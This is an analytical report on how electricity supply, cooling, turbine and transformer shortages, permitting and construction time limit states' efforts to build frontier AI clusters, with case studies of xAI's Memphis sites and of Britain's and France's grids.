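# Electricity and data-center construction as limits on state AI programs

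## What a frontier AI cluster needs from a power system

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so each site needs a large power supply and a cooling system to match. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in the world, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, needed 13 megawatts (MW), according to *AI Supercomputers*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. By November 2026, the largest sites had reached about 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW), compared with the average of about 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws.

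A frontier cluster is a group of AI chips large enough to train models that rival the best of the day. A state that wants one needs hundreds of megawatts to a gigawatt of steady electricity in one place, as well as cooling equipment. It also needs either a grid connection (the lines, substations and permission to draw on the public network) or its own power plant. Construction has to finish before the leading clusters become much larger than the new one.

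A single site would use only a small share of the power in the United States or China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 3.3 GW site, the largest that companies were then planning, would use about 0.5% of national power in the US, 0.25% in China, 5% in France and 9% in Britain. Even 9% might be manageable as a national total, but delivering that much power to one small region is harder, and a country's total output is a poor guide to whether its grid can do it.

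### From the chip to the meter

A site needs more power than the combined ratings of its AI chips. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking, which raise the power per AI chip by 53% in Nvidia's GB200 systems. The switches that connect the servers and the machines that manage them add another 14%. The total is the site's IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware alone needs.

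Cooling, lighting and electrical losses come on top. Engineers express them through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility power divided by IT power. With a PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI arrived at a combined factor of 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, so a site draws about 2.4 watts for every watt that reaches the AI chips. The whole chain fits in three lines:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
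- Facility power = IT power × PUE
- Energy per year (TWh) = facility power (GW) × 8.76 × share of full use

The 8.76 comes from the 8,760 hours in a year: 1 GW running throughout uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The formulas can be applied to the first block of chips at Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI. A SpaceX stock-market filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets the 210 MW as server power, which works out to 1.9 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Multiplying the 210 MW by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. For this block, the site would then have to draw 287 MW at a PUE of 1.2, or 335 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

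Since chips differ so much, analysts count computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, in 8-bit arithmetic. The 110,000 newer processors in Memphis come to 278,000 H100e.

This report compares countries using the same reference load, a site with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2. The site draws 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 GW in total, and at full use it consumes 1.2 × 8.76 = 10.5 TWh a year.

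Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 as the default PUE at full load for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest cloud networks) and 1.4 for other operators. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. For a state with no experience of building at this scale, 1.2 would be a good result. At a PUE of 1.4, the same computers need 1.4 GW and 12.3 TWh a year.

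Assuming full use, however, is pessimistic, because idle time and maintenance bring average consumption down to 60–80% of capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks. For the reference load, that would mean 6.3 to 8.4 TWh a year. The grid must still be able to supply the full 1.2 GW, because the operator may want to run every chip at once.

Electricity costs little compared with the hardware it powers. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. Even at a fairly high price of $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity for the reference load would cost about $1 billion a year. Because the hardware would sit idle without power, a developer will pay a good deal extra to get power a year sooner. Cheap energy is therefore less of an attraction for data centers than for aluminium smelters, and a state has more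 to offer if it can deliver power quickly.

### The peak hour and the year

A country may lack the capacity to serve a cluster in the hour of highest demand, the fuel to serve it over a year, or both.

A hypothetical country has power plants that could produce 20 GW on paper, their nameplate capacity. Repairs, hot weather and shortages of fuel and water reduce this to 15 GW of available capacity. Demand averages 10 GW and peaks at 14.5 GW. Over a year, the plants could generate about 44 TWh more than consumers use, four times what the reference load needs. But only 0.5 GW is spare in the peak hour, so connecting the reference load leaves the country 0.7 GW short, which is called a peak deficit. Unless someone builds more plants or uses less power, the grid operator has to cut off some consumers.

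A country can also have idle power plants but no fuel to run them. A gas plant that converts half the heat in its fuel into electricity would use roughly 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year to supply the reference load. That is a modest amount for a large gas exporter, but a country that already rations gas in winter may be unable to obtain it. Annual totals can also mislead. A solar farm that generates 10.5 TWh a year produces as much energy as the reference load uses, but none of it at night. A cluster needs firm power, meaning electricity it can count on at every hour, so solar farms need batteries or other plants as backup.

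The peak deficit is the more negotiable of the two shortages. Epoch AI describes an arrangement in which a data center cuts its load sharply for about 1% to 5% of the time, when demand on the grid is highest, in exchange for power that the utility would otherwise have refused it. Five percent of a year is 438 hours. Even if the reference load shut down completely for all of them, it would give up only about 0.5 TWh. The owner would lose up to 18 days of computing a year, which is a real loss but would not make the project unworkable. This arrangement would be enough for the invented country if the deficit stayed within those hours. It would not solve a chronic shortage, because a cluster that must stop every afternoon for a whole summer exceeds any such allowance. The other solution is on-site generation, which means power plants at or near the data center, such as the gas turbines that xAI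 installed near Memphis.

How much power a state needs also depends on what it wants the cluster for. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that operators can run many workloads side by side or divide a site among several users. Besides training, AI companies need chips for experiments, which test methods before a large training run, and for inference, which is running a trained model for users. In a forecast with EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, Epoch AI put the split between training, experiments and inference at roughly a third each. A 1 GW site with that split would use about 330 MW for training.

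At the time of that forecast, the largest training runs drew a little over 100 MW, and the forecast for 2030 was 4 to 16 GW. The range is wide because nobody knows how long the growth in training compute will last, and the forecasters did not model whether anyone could supply the power. A state that wants to train one respectable model, with few users and few experiments, could manage with much less than the reference load, but one trying to keep up with the leading companies would soon need more. A state could also spread a run across several sites linked by fast networks (distributed training), as Google DeepMind has already done across more than one campus. This makes it easier to use spare grid capacity wherever it exists, but it does not reduce the total power needed nationally.

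### Removing the heat

A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, uses about 10 kW in an ordinary data center. A rack of similar size with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kW. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so AI data centers use liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and transfers their heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

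Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chip, but the site still has to get that heat out of the building. According to Epoch AI, sites mostly use evaporation or outside air to do this. In an evaporative system, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water. That loop runs to a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. In a dry system, fans blow outside air across coils containing the hot fluid, which stays in a closed loop. Some dry systems include a chiller, and others work without one when the weather is cool enough. Sites can also release warm water into a river, though this harms aquatic life and US law restricts it.

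A site that shed 1 GW of heat entirely by evaporating water would use about 420 kilograms of water a second, since each kilogram absorbs about 2.4 megajoules as it evaporates. That is 36,000 cubic metres a day, or 13 million a year. Real cooling towers will differ from this estimate because some heat leaves by warming the air, and operators have to drain and replace part of the water before salts build up in it. On Epoch AI's figures, all the data centers in the United States together used about 17.4 billion gallons (66 million cubic metres) directly in 2023, so one site with the reference load could use about a fifth as much as the entire industry did. American agriculture uses some 2,000 times as much water as the data centers, but one site's use would still be significant in a desert or in a town with one aquifer.

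Dry cooling saves most of that water but uses more electricity. Air-cooled chillers can draw up to twice as much power as water-cooled ones, according to Epoch AI. If water-cooled chillers at the reference load drew 100 MW, air-cooled ones might draw as much as 200 MW. The extra 100 MW would raise the PUE by 0.1 and annual consumption by almost 0.9 TWh. Several of the largest American builders use dry cooling anyway. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment, and Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, reports that over 90% of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses dry cooling.

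A cool climate like Wisconsin's reduces the electricity needed to cool a data center. Outside air can carry heat away from water only while the air is cooler, and the smaller the difference, the more air the fans have to move. Once the air is warmer than the water the chips require, compressors have to cool the water, and they use more electricity with each further degree. Evaporation can cool water below the air temperature when the air is dry, but it helps much less on a humid coast in August.

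Climate affects the PUE most on the hottest afternoons, when households are also running their air conditioners. The grid has to meet that peak, even though cooler nights and winters may keep a hot country's annual average fairly low. Epoch AI therefore uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of the two capacities, and expects it to be slightly higher than the yearly average. The reference load uses 1.2 for both power and energy, which probably overstates annual consumption a little in a cool country and understates the summer peak in a hot one.

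### How large the largest sites are

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle in Indiana first, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon built the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW, and Abilene in Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate building program, was third with 824 MW. These figures include only the power each site could already draw. At a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle needs about 1.24 GW at the meter, very close to the reference load.

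These figures are estimates, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of 740 to 1,450 MW. We can therefore be much more confident that several sites have reached roughly a gigawatt than about which one is the largest. What appears to be a later edition of Epoch AI's data puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW.

Epoch AI put the power record for a single site at 237 MW in August 2024, 278 MW in February 2025 and 398 MW that June. By the summer of 2026, the record was about 950 MW. The fitted trend doubles every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

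Compute at the record-holding sites has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which multiplies compute by 3.3 and power by 2.3 in a year. Compute per watt has therefore grown by roughly 43% a year, close to the 40% or so that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware. Better chips have slowed the growth in power demand, but demand still more than doubles each year.

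If power continued to double every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026, the largest site would reach about 3,600 MW by May 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, would fall well short of that. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projected 2,263 MW of IT power there by the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time closer to 16 months.

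Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear and close the shortfall, but it would have to be built quickly. Colossus 2, a notably fast project, took about 16 months to go from the first land clearing to 946 MW. A 3,600 MW site that had not broken ground by late 2026 would have little more time than that to grow almost four times as large. Schedules also tend to slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave September 2027 as Fairwater's expected completion date, about eight months before the current estimate. Growth in the size of single sites seems more likely than not to slow somewhat, though companies may keep adding power at the old rate by building more sites at once.

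The trend is discouraging either way for a state that starts from nothing. Among the sites that Epoch followed in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. If a government breaks ground on the reference load in November 2026 and finishes in two years, the new cluster will have a little under half the power of the world's largest site if that site is then Fairwater, or less than a fifth if the ten-month trend has held.

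### What less efficient chips do to the power bill

Access to chips is a separate limit from power, and it depends largely on US export controls. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reported agreements under which the Abu Dhabi company G42, its American partner Oracle, or both could buy about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, could not replace the chips Nvidia withholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

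How much electricity a state needs also depends on which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia running Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 kW per H100e. The first phase of Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, should have 253,000 H100e on 200 MW, or about 0.8 kW per H100e. At the UAE site's ratio, the 1 GW reference load would support about 1.27 million H100e. The table shows how much power the same amount of computing would need at other sites' efficiencies, assuming a PUE of 1.2 and full use in every case.

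| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | kW per H100e | IT power for 1.27 million H100e (GW) | Facility power (GW) | Energy per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (projected, 2028) | 4,528,000 | 2,263 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 6.6 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (projected, December 2026) | 253,000 | 200 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Colossus 2 (August 2026 estimate) | 1,112,000 | 946 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
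| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 1.27 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 2.10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 27.9 |

The last row is the less efficient variant of the reference load. It needs 2.7 GW of IT power, or 3.2 GW at the meter, and uses about 28 TWh a year. Cooling affects power use much less than the choice of chips does. Moving from a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 adds a sixth to power use, while moving from Nvidia's recent chips to those at Horinger multiplies it by 2.7. A country that could barely supply the reference load at its summer peak would need another 2 GW for this variant.

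The comparison is rough. Both estimates of IT power have the usual margin of error, and the UAE figure is a projection for buildings that were still under construction. Epoch AI's chip count for Horinger also assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use. If the 170 MW is what the buildings could support when full, the installed chips need less than that, and the true figure would be nearer 1.6 kW per H100e. The less efficient variant would then need about 2 GW of IT power.

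Other factors raise the power requirement. An H100e measures rated peak performance and counts 8-bit integer arithmetic as equal to 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, although most frontier training uses floating point. A chip that reaches its rating only with integers is therefore less useful for training than the count implies. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. If engineers get less out of each chip, they need more chips and more power for the same model. So 2.7 GW is a fair central estimate for a state that has to rely on such hardware, with an uncertainty of perhaps half a gigawatt or more in either direction.

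American sites recently needed about as much power per H100e as Horinger's 2.1 kW. The Google site that held the record in August 2024 needed about 3 kW, and Colossus 1, the older xAI cluster in Memphis, had about 200,000 H100e on 278 MW in February 2025, or 1.4 kW each. Horinger is perhaps two years behind in efficiency, which is serious mainly because the leading sites keep improving. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to run about 2 million H100e on 1 GW by early 2028, or 0.5 kW each, and Horinger to run 141,000 H100e on 351 MW at about the same date, or 2.5 kW each. Much of the Horinger projection depends on one unfinished building and a new generation of Huawei chips, so the exact ratio may well be wrong. If it is roughly right, a state with access only to Huawei's chips would need about five times the power for the same computing capacity.

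## xAI's Colossus in Memphis: building faster than the grid can connect

In the United States, a developer can build and start up a large data center in 18 to 36 months, but a new transmission line takes five to ten years to plan, permit and energize. Both estimates come from *POWER* magazine, as cited by Quartz (2026). xAI worked around this gap at its two Memphis clusters by taking what power the grid could offer and generating much of the rest itself with gas turbines delivered on trailers.

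### Colossus 1

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first cluster in June 2024, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI moved into an empty Electrolux appliance factory, so it did not have to construct a building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the work took 122 days, and Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100 equivalents to September 2.

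The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 MW of grid power for the site that November. By February 2025, Colossus 1's 278 MW of IT power required about 330 MW in total, even with a PUE of 1.2. The grid allocation covered less than half of that.

xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, which it started without an air permit under an exemption that lasts 364 days. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the site had as many as 35 turbines before xAI removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. Shelby County issued the permit in July 2025, and opponents had appealed it by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt*.

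### Colossus 2 and its power plant

On March 7, 2025, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and 100 acres of neighboring land. By August 22, the site had 119 air-cooled chillers by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' count, enough to cool about 200 MW. They describe this as going from zero to 200 MW in six months, but the figure measures cooling capacity rather than computers in operation. Epoch AI records no working chips on September 8 and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s on October 19, so xAI took between six and seven and a half months from purchase to operation. That is still much faster than the 15 months that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took to do as much.

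Most of the known generating equipment for Colossus 2 is in another state. After the resistance in Memphis, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the border, and ran medium-voltage lines from there to the data center. Mississippi's regulator let xAI run turbines on trailers for up to 12 months without a permit. Seven 35 MW turbines were running by September 2025. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, counted at least 27 turbines with at least 495 MW of capacity in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. By October, the dispute covered 69 turbines.

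xAI rented many of these machines. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company, had about 400 MW of its 600 MW fleet working for xAI in 2025, and xAI accounted for 67% of its 1,700 MW order book. A second buyer in the same hurry would have found little left at Solaris.

Even 495 MW was probably not enough for Colossus 2. In April 2026, the site had about 560,000 H100e, twice its first block of chips, so at full load it would have drawn about 570 MW at a PUE of 1.2. Unless it was running below full load, the rest must have come from the grid or from turbines the NAACP didn't count.

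The site also has a large bank of batteries. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, and their demand can change faster than a turbine can follow. The batteries absorb those swings and carry the load for a while if a turbine fails. xAI bought $506 million in goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mostly container-sized Megapack batteries, according to Electrek (2026). In 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI that February, installed a gigawatt-scale set of Megapacks alongside the turbines, according to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing.

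### The permit dispute

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the Southaven turbines were "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on its trailer. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The NAACP sued in April. In June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case, calling the data center a matter of national security.

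Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to order the turbines shut off while the case continued.

xAI has done better with its permanent plant. State regulators approved 41 turbines for it in March 2026 and upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, as reported by Illan Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. Under an agreed order, xAI will remove the 69 temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027 and replace them with the permitted 1.2 GW plant, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. The new turbines are late, so the state has let some of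 the temporary ones run for five more months, as reported in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). A court could still shut the temporary turbines down early, but so far xAI has been able to keep using them.

People living near the plant have borne much of the harm from building this quickly. The NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines alone could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog. xAI's application for the permanent plant, which would have more than twice the capacity, puts emissions of harmful air pollutants at a little over 1,300 tons a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If both figures are about right, though they come from opposing parties, the temporary turbines pollute roughly three times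 as much per megawatt.

The fines would be modest compared with the cost of the hardware. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The servers and networks in a 1 GW site cost $26 billion, or $14 million a day over five years. Even if the court fined xAI separately for each of the 69 turbines, the total would be $8.6 million a day. An injunction would be much more expensive, and SpaceX acknowledges that risk in its filing. It still plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile units, according to The Decoder.

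A government that wants a cluster can exempt it from domestic air rules, so permitting would be easier than it was for xAI, but the government would still have to obtain the equipment.

### The physical bill for a gigawatt

**Capital.** In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a data center cost about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for cooling and electrical equipment, buildings, labor and land. For the reference load's 1 GW of IT power, these non-IT costs come to about $12 billion. Epoch's list does not include a power plant. Turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to EPRI research reported by Utility Dive. At the higher price, 1.2 GW would add about $3.6 billion, bringing the total to about $16 billion, excluding chips and other IT hardware.

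GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for large gas turbines. The smaller turbines in Memphis and Southaven include models from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company. Several makers also sell aeroderivatives, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators.

Reported waits for gas turbines vary widely, partly because they refer to different machines. In October 2025, S&P Global reported waits of 12 to 18 months for new aeroderivative turbines and said GE Vernova was supplying 29 of them, totaling nearly 1 GW, to OpenAI's Stargate program. Two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that many new orders were getting delivery slots from 2028 to 2030. The investment bank Jefferies puts the wait for turbines in general at close to five years, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Gas Turbine Manufacturers Ramp Up to Meet Demand from Data Centers*, and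 Quartz cites waits of up to seven years.

The turbine shortage may be easing. Jefferies expects waits to shorten from 2027 as manufacturers expand, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes a surge in turbines available on the secondary market. A buyer with cash in late 2026 could probably get a turbine in less than five years, at least a smaller one.

The hardest turbine parts to make are the blades and vanes that sit in the hottest gas. A batch often takes 60 to 90 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*. SpaceX is building its own foundry, which Musk says could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner. But iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vstoupit do plynové energetiky. SpaceX má vyrábět díly pro turbíny*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that setting up new production takes four years or more,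 and that the vacuum furnaces alone take over two years to arrive. More than half of a new line's blades may be scrap for a long time. Casting also destroys the wax models and ceramic cores, so a rival cannot work out the process from a finished blade. A sanctioned state that smuggled in turbines would therefore still struggle to make its own.

**Gas.** Floodlight's report on the permit puts the permanent plant's potential greenhouse-gas emissions at more than 6 million tons a year. Burning natural gas releases about 56 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so emitting 6 million US tons means burning roughly 97 million gigajoules of gas a year, or 2.6 billion cubic metres. That is 30% more than an efficient plant would need for the reference load, because small turbines waste more heat. The pipeline has to deliver about 7 million cubic metres a day without interruption. Building beside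 a large existing pipeline or a gas field avoids most of the work of laying a new pipeline.

Quartz, citing an analysis of Wood Mackenzie data, reports average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the transmission grid. The main makers outside China include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Hyundai. A plant close to its data center can avoid some of this wait, since small turbines generate power at medium voltage and xAI's lines from Southaven carry it at medium voltage.

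Switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faults, comes from ABB, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Eaton, among others. Waits of a year or more for it have been common. Latitude Media reports that Jefferies thinks high-voltage equipment could become the next shortage as turbines become easier to get.

If 119 chillers can cool 200 MW, the reference load needs around 600. Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin all make large chillers. xAI had its first 119 on site within six months of buying the warehouse, so chillers seem to be a minor obstacle for a buyer who can order from any supplier.

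Jefferies calls the shortage of skilled workers who can assemble these systems a "persistent, inflexible problem". A fast project needs hundreds of electricians and commissioning engineers (the people who test and start up the equipment) at the same time. A rich state can hire them abroad, but a state under sanctions has to take them from its own power stations and factories.

Sanctions treat most of this equipment alike. Turbines and chillers fall under chapter 84 of the international customs code, and generators, transformers, switchgear and batteries fall under chapter 85. UN Security Council Resolution 2397 (2017) forbids every country to supply industrial machinery in either chapter to North Korea, so even China is formally barred from selling it a transformer. In May 2023 the United States extended its license requirement for exports to Russia to cover everything in both chapters. The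 American embargo on Iran covers nearly all goods.

No UN measure stops China from selling Russia or Iran ordinary transformers, switchgear and chillers, all of which Chinese factories make in quantity. Gas turbines are harder to replace, because Chinese makers have less experience with them than the three leading suppliers, none of which is a dependable source for either country. Russia and Iran also have their own turbine industries, and each country's prospects depend largely on how much power those industries could help it generate.

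### Can a determined state skip the grid?

On-site generation removes the wait for a grid connection, but the operator then has to provide the reliability that the grid would have supplied. xAI's permanent plant has 41 turbines of about 29 MW each, and their total of 1.2 GW happens to match the reference load. If each turbine were out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 41 would run together only 12% of the time (0.95⁴¹). The operator would need 47 turbines to have at least 41 running 99% of the time.

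Six spare turbines would cost about $0.5 billion at $3,000 per kilowatt, which is little compared with the cost of leaving chips idle. Keeping the whole fleet in repair for years is harder. The foundries that cast blades are fully booked through 2029 or 2030, according to Mint's *SpaceX to set up Turbine Blade Foundry in Texas*, so replacement parts compete with new turbines for the same capacity. Batteries and a partial grid connection reduce the number of spares needed, but a site with no grid connection would also have to handle faults that stop several turbines at once, such as a drop in pipeline pressure.

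Unlike xAI, a government can divert the output of an existing power plant to the cluster, even if that leaves other customers short. This could be by far the fastest route for a sanctioned state, because the turbines, gas supply and operators are already in place. But if the country has no spare capacity, it will fall short at peak demand by as much power as the cluster uses, and the government will have to decide whose power to cut.

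Among the countries in this report, the Gulf states are the best placed to copy xAI, since they have gas, money and access to most of the suppliers. Britain and France can buy the same turbines but would have to run them on largely imported gas. Russia has ample gas but poor access to the best turbines. Iran has enormous gas reserves but still runs short in winter, and North Korea has neither a gas industry nor a legal supplier, so bypassing the grid would not remove the main obstacle in either country.

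### How long a new site would take

The table compares six sites, mainly using Epoch AI's log. Where the start of construction is unclear, the table counts from the site's first entry in the log, so the true time could be longer if work had already begun.

| Site | Start of count | Months to first computers | Months to a later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | March 2025 | 6–7.5 | 16 (946 MW of IT power) |
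| Stargate Abilene, Texas | about June 2024 | about 15 | about 29 (824 MW) |
| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | May 2025 | 13 (projected) | 28 (2.0 million H100e, projected) |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | June 2025 | 18 (projected) | 31 (2.0 million H100e, projected) |
| Sines, Portugal | October 2024 | 17 | 35 (470,000 H100e, projected) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | 36 (projected) | 36 (3.7 million H100e, projected) |

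Colossus 2 is clearly the exception, and the projections may be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. All five appear to have missed their dates. Based on Epoch's capacity figures and a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle probably reached that level around March instead of January, and Colossus 2 in early summer instead of February. Abilene, due in July, had only just about reached 1 GW by November.

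Meta's Prometheus was due in May and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in March. At the end of November, Epoch AI still estimated their IT power at 676 MW and 636 MW, or roughly 810 MW and 760 MW at the meter. Any one of these estimates could easily be wrong, but all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Delays are also common beyond the largest sites. According to an April Bloomberg report cited by Electrical Contractor, between a third and a half of the American data centers planned for 2026 were likely to be late or canceled.

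A state that started in November 2026 and matched Colossus 2's pace would have about 950 MW of IT power in March 2028. At Abilene's pace, it would have somewhat less than that in April 2029. Transformers ordered at the start would arrive in spring 2029 if they took the average 128 weeks, and a new large turbine with a five-year wait would arrive in late 2031. A first-time builder with free access to suppliers can therefore expect to need two and a half to three years, and one under sanctions would probably need longer.

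xAI's choice of sites may be the most useful thing for a state to copy. Epoch AI allows about 150 days from when a building's roof is finished to when the computers inside start running. A state with an empty factory near a working power plant could skip much of the construction and perhaps have its first few hundred megawatts within a year, if it already had the chips.

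## Britain and France: the wait for a connection and a nuclear surplus

Britain and France have similar populations and incomes, and both can buy chips and electrical equipment from Western suppliers. But France's nuclear reactors help it produce far more electricity than it uses, while Britain imports power, much of it from France. If a shortage of power plants were the main obstacle to AI data centers, they should be much easier to host in France than in Britain.

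AI data centers in the United States may need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, according to Epoch AI. The upper figure is about 90% of Britain's average electricity output in 2024 and 50% of France's. Each country's plants could produce well above that average if they all ran at once. Even so, neither country could host a fleet of data centers as large as America's without rebuilding much of its power system.

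One frontier cluster is far more manageable. According to Enerdata's *France's thermal power generation hits 75-year low*, France produced 547.5 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 62.5 GW. Epoch AI's percentage implies an average of about 33 GW for Britain. The table compares the reference load, 1.2 GW at the meter, with these averages and with peak demand. The British peak comes from *Curate* (2026), by the energy regulator Ofgem, and the French peak from the grid operator RTE.

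| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (GW) | about 33 | 62.5 |
| Reference load as a share of average output | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Recent peak demand (GW) | 45 | 88 |
| Reference load as a share of peak demand | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Britain has enough power plants for one such cluster, but not many. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, expected supply to exceed peak demand by about 6 GW in the winter of 2025–26. The reference load would use a fifth of that margin. But the government estimates in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, which would use the whole margin unless new plants open.

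For a single cluster, location is the harder problem. Most of Britain's wind power is in Scotland and the north of England, while most demand is in the south-east, and the lines between them cannot carry enough. Dumitriu (2026) explains in *Build the grid (and make data centres pay for it)* that the grid operator increasingly has to pay wind farms to switch off and gas plants to start up at short notice. Britain can therefore have spare power in one region and still be unable to connect a data center in another.

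### How the British queue works

The developer of a large site applies to NESO, or to the company that runs the local network, for a connection. Engineers work out which lines and substations need upgrading, and the developer receives an offer of a certain capacity from a certain date. A developer who accepts holds that capacity in the queue. Planners have to allow for it when they consider later applications, even if nobody ever builds the data center.

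Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity in Britain's queue for new demand connections grew from 41 GW to 125 GW. About 315 data center projects account for about 73 GW of the total, and 40 of them are for at least 500 MW each. Building all 315 would cost £693 billion on Ofgem's assumptions, or about 23% of Britain's annual GDP, and most will probably never be built.

Developers join the queue anyway because a place costs little and can be worth a lot. Land with planning permission and a grid connection sells for far more than land without them, so a developer can apply for several sites and make a good return by selling one. The German utility RWE recently made a €225 million gain selling a British data center development, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026). Ofgem also found that the owners of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects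 had switched their applications to data centers.

Some projects in the queue are serious. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* cites a voluntary NESO survey in which developers of 71 data centers, totaling around 20 GW, reported a financial commitment and a final investment decision. The developers had an obvious reason to look committed, but if even a third of that capacity is genuine, it would cover the government's 2030 target.

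### Reforming the queue

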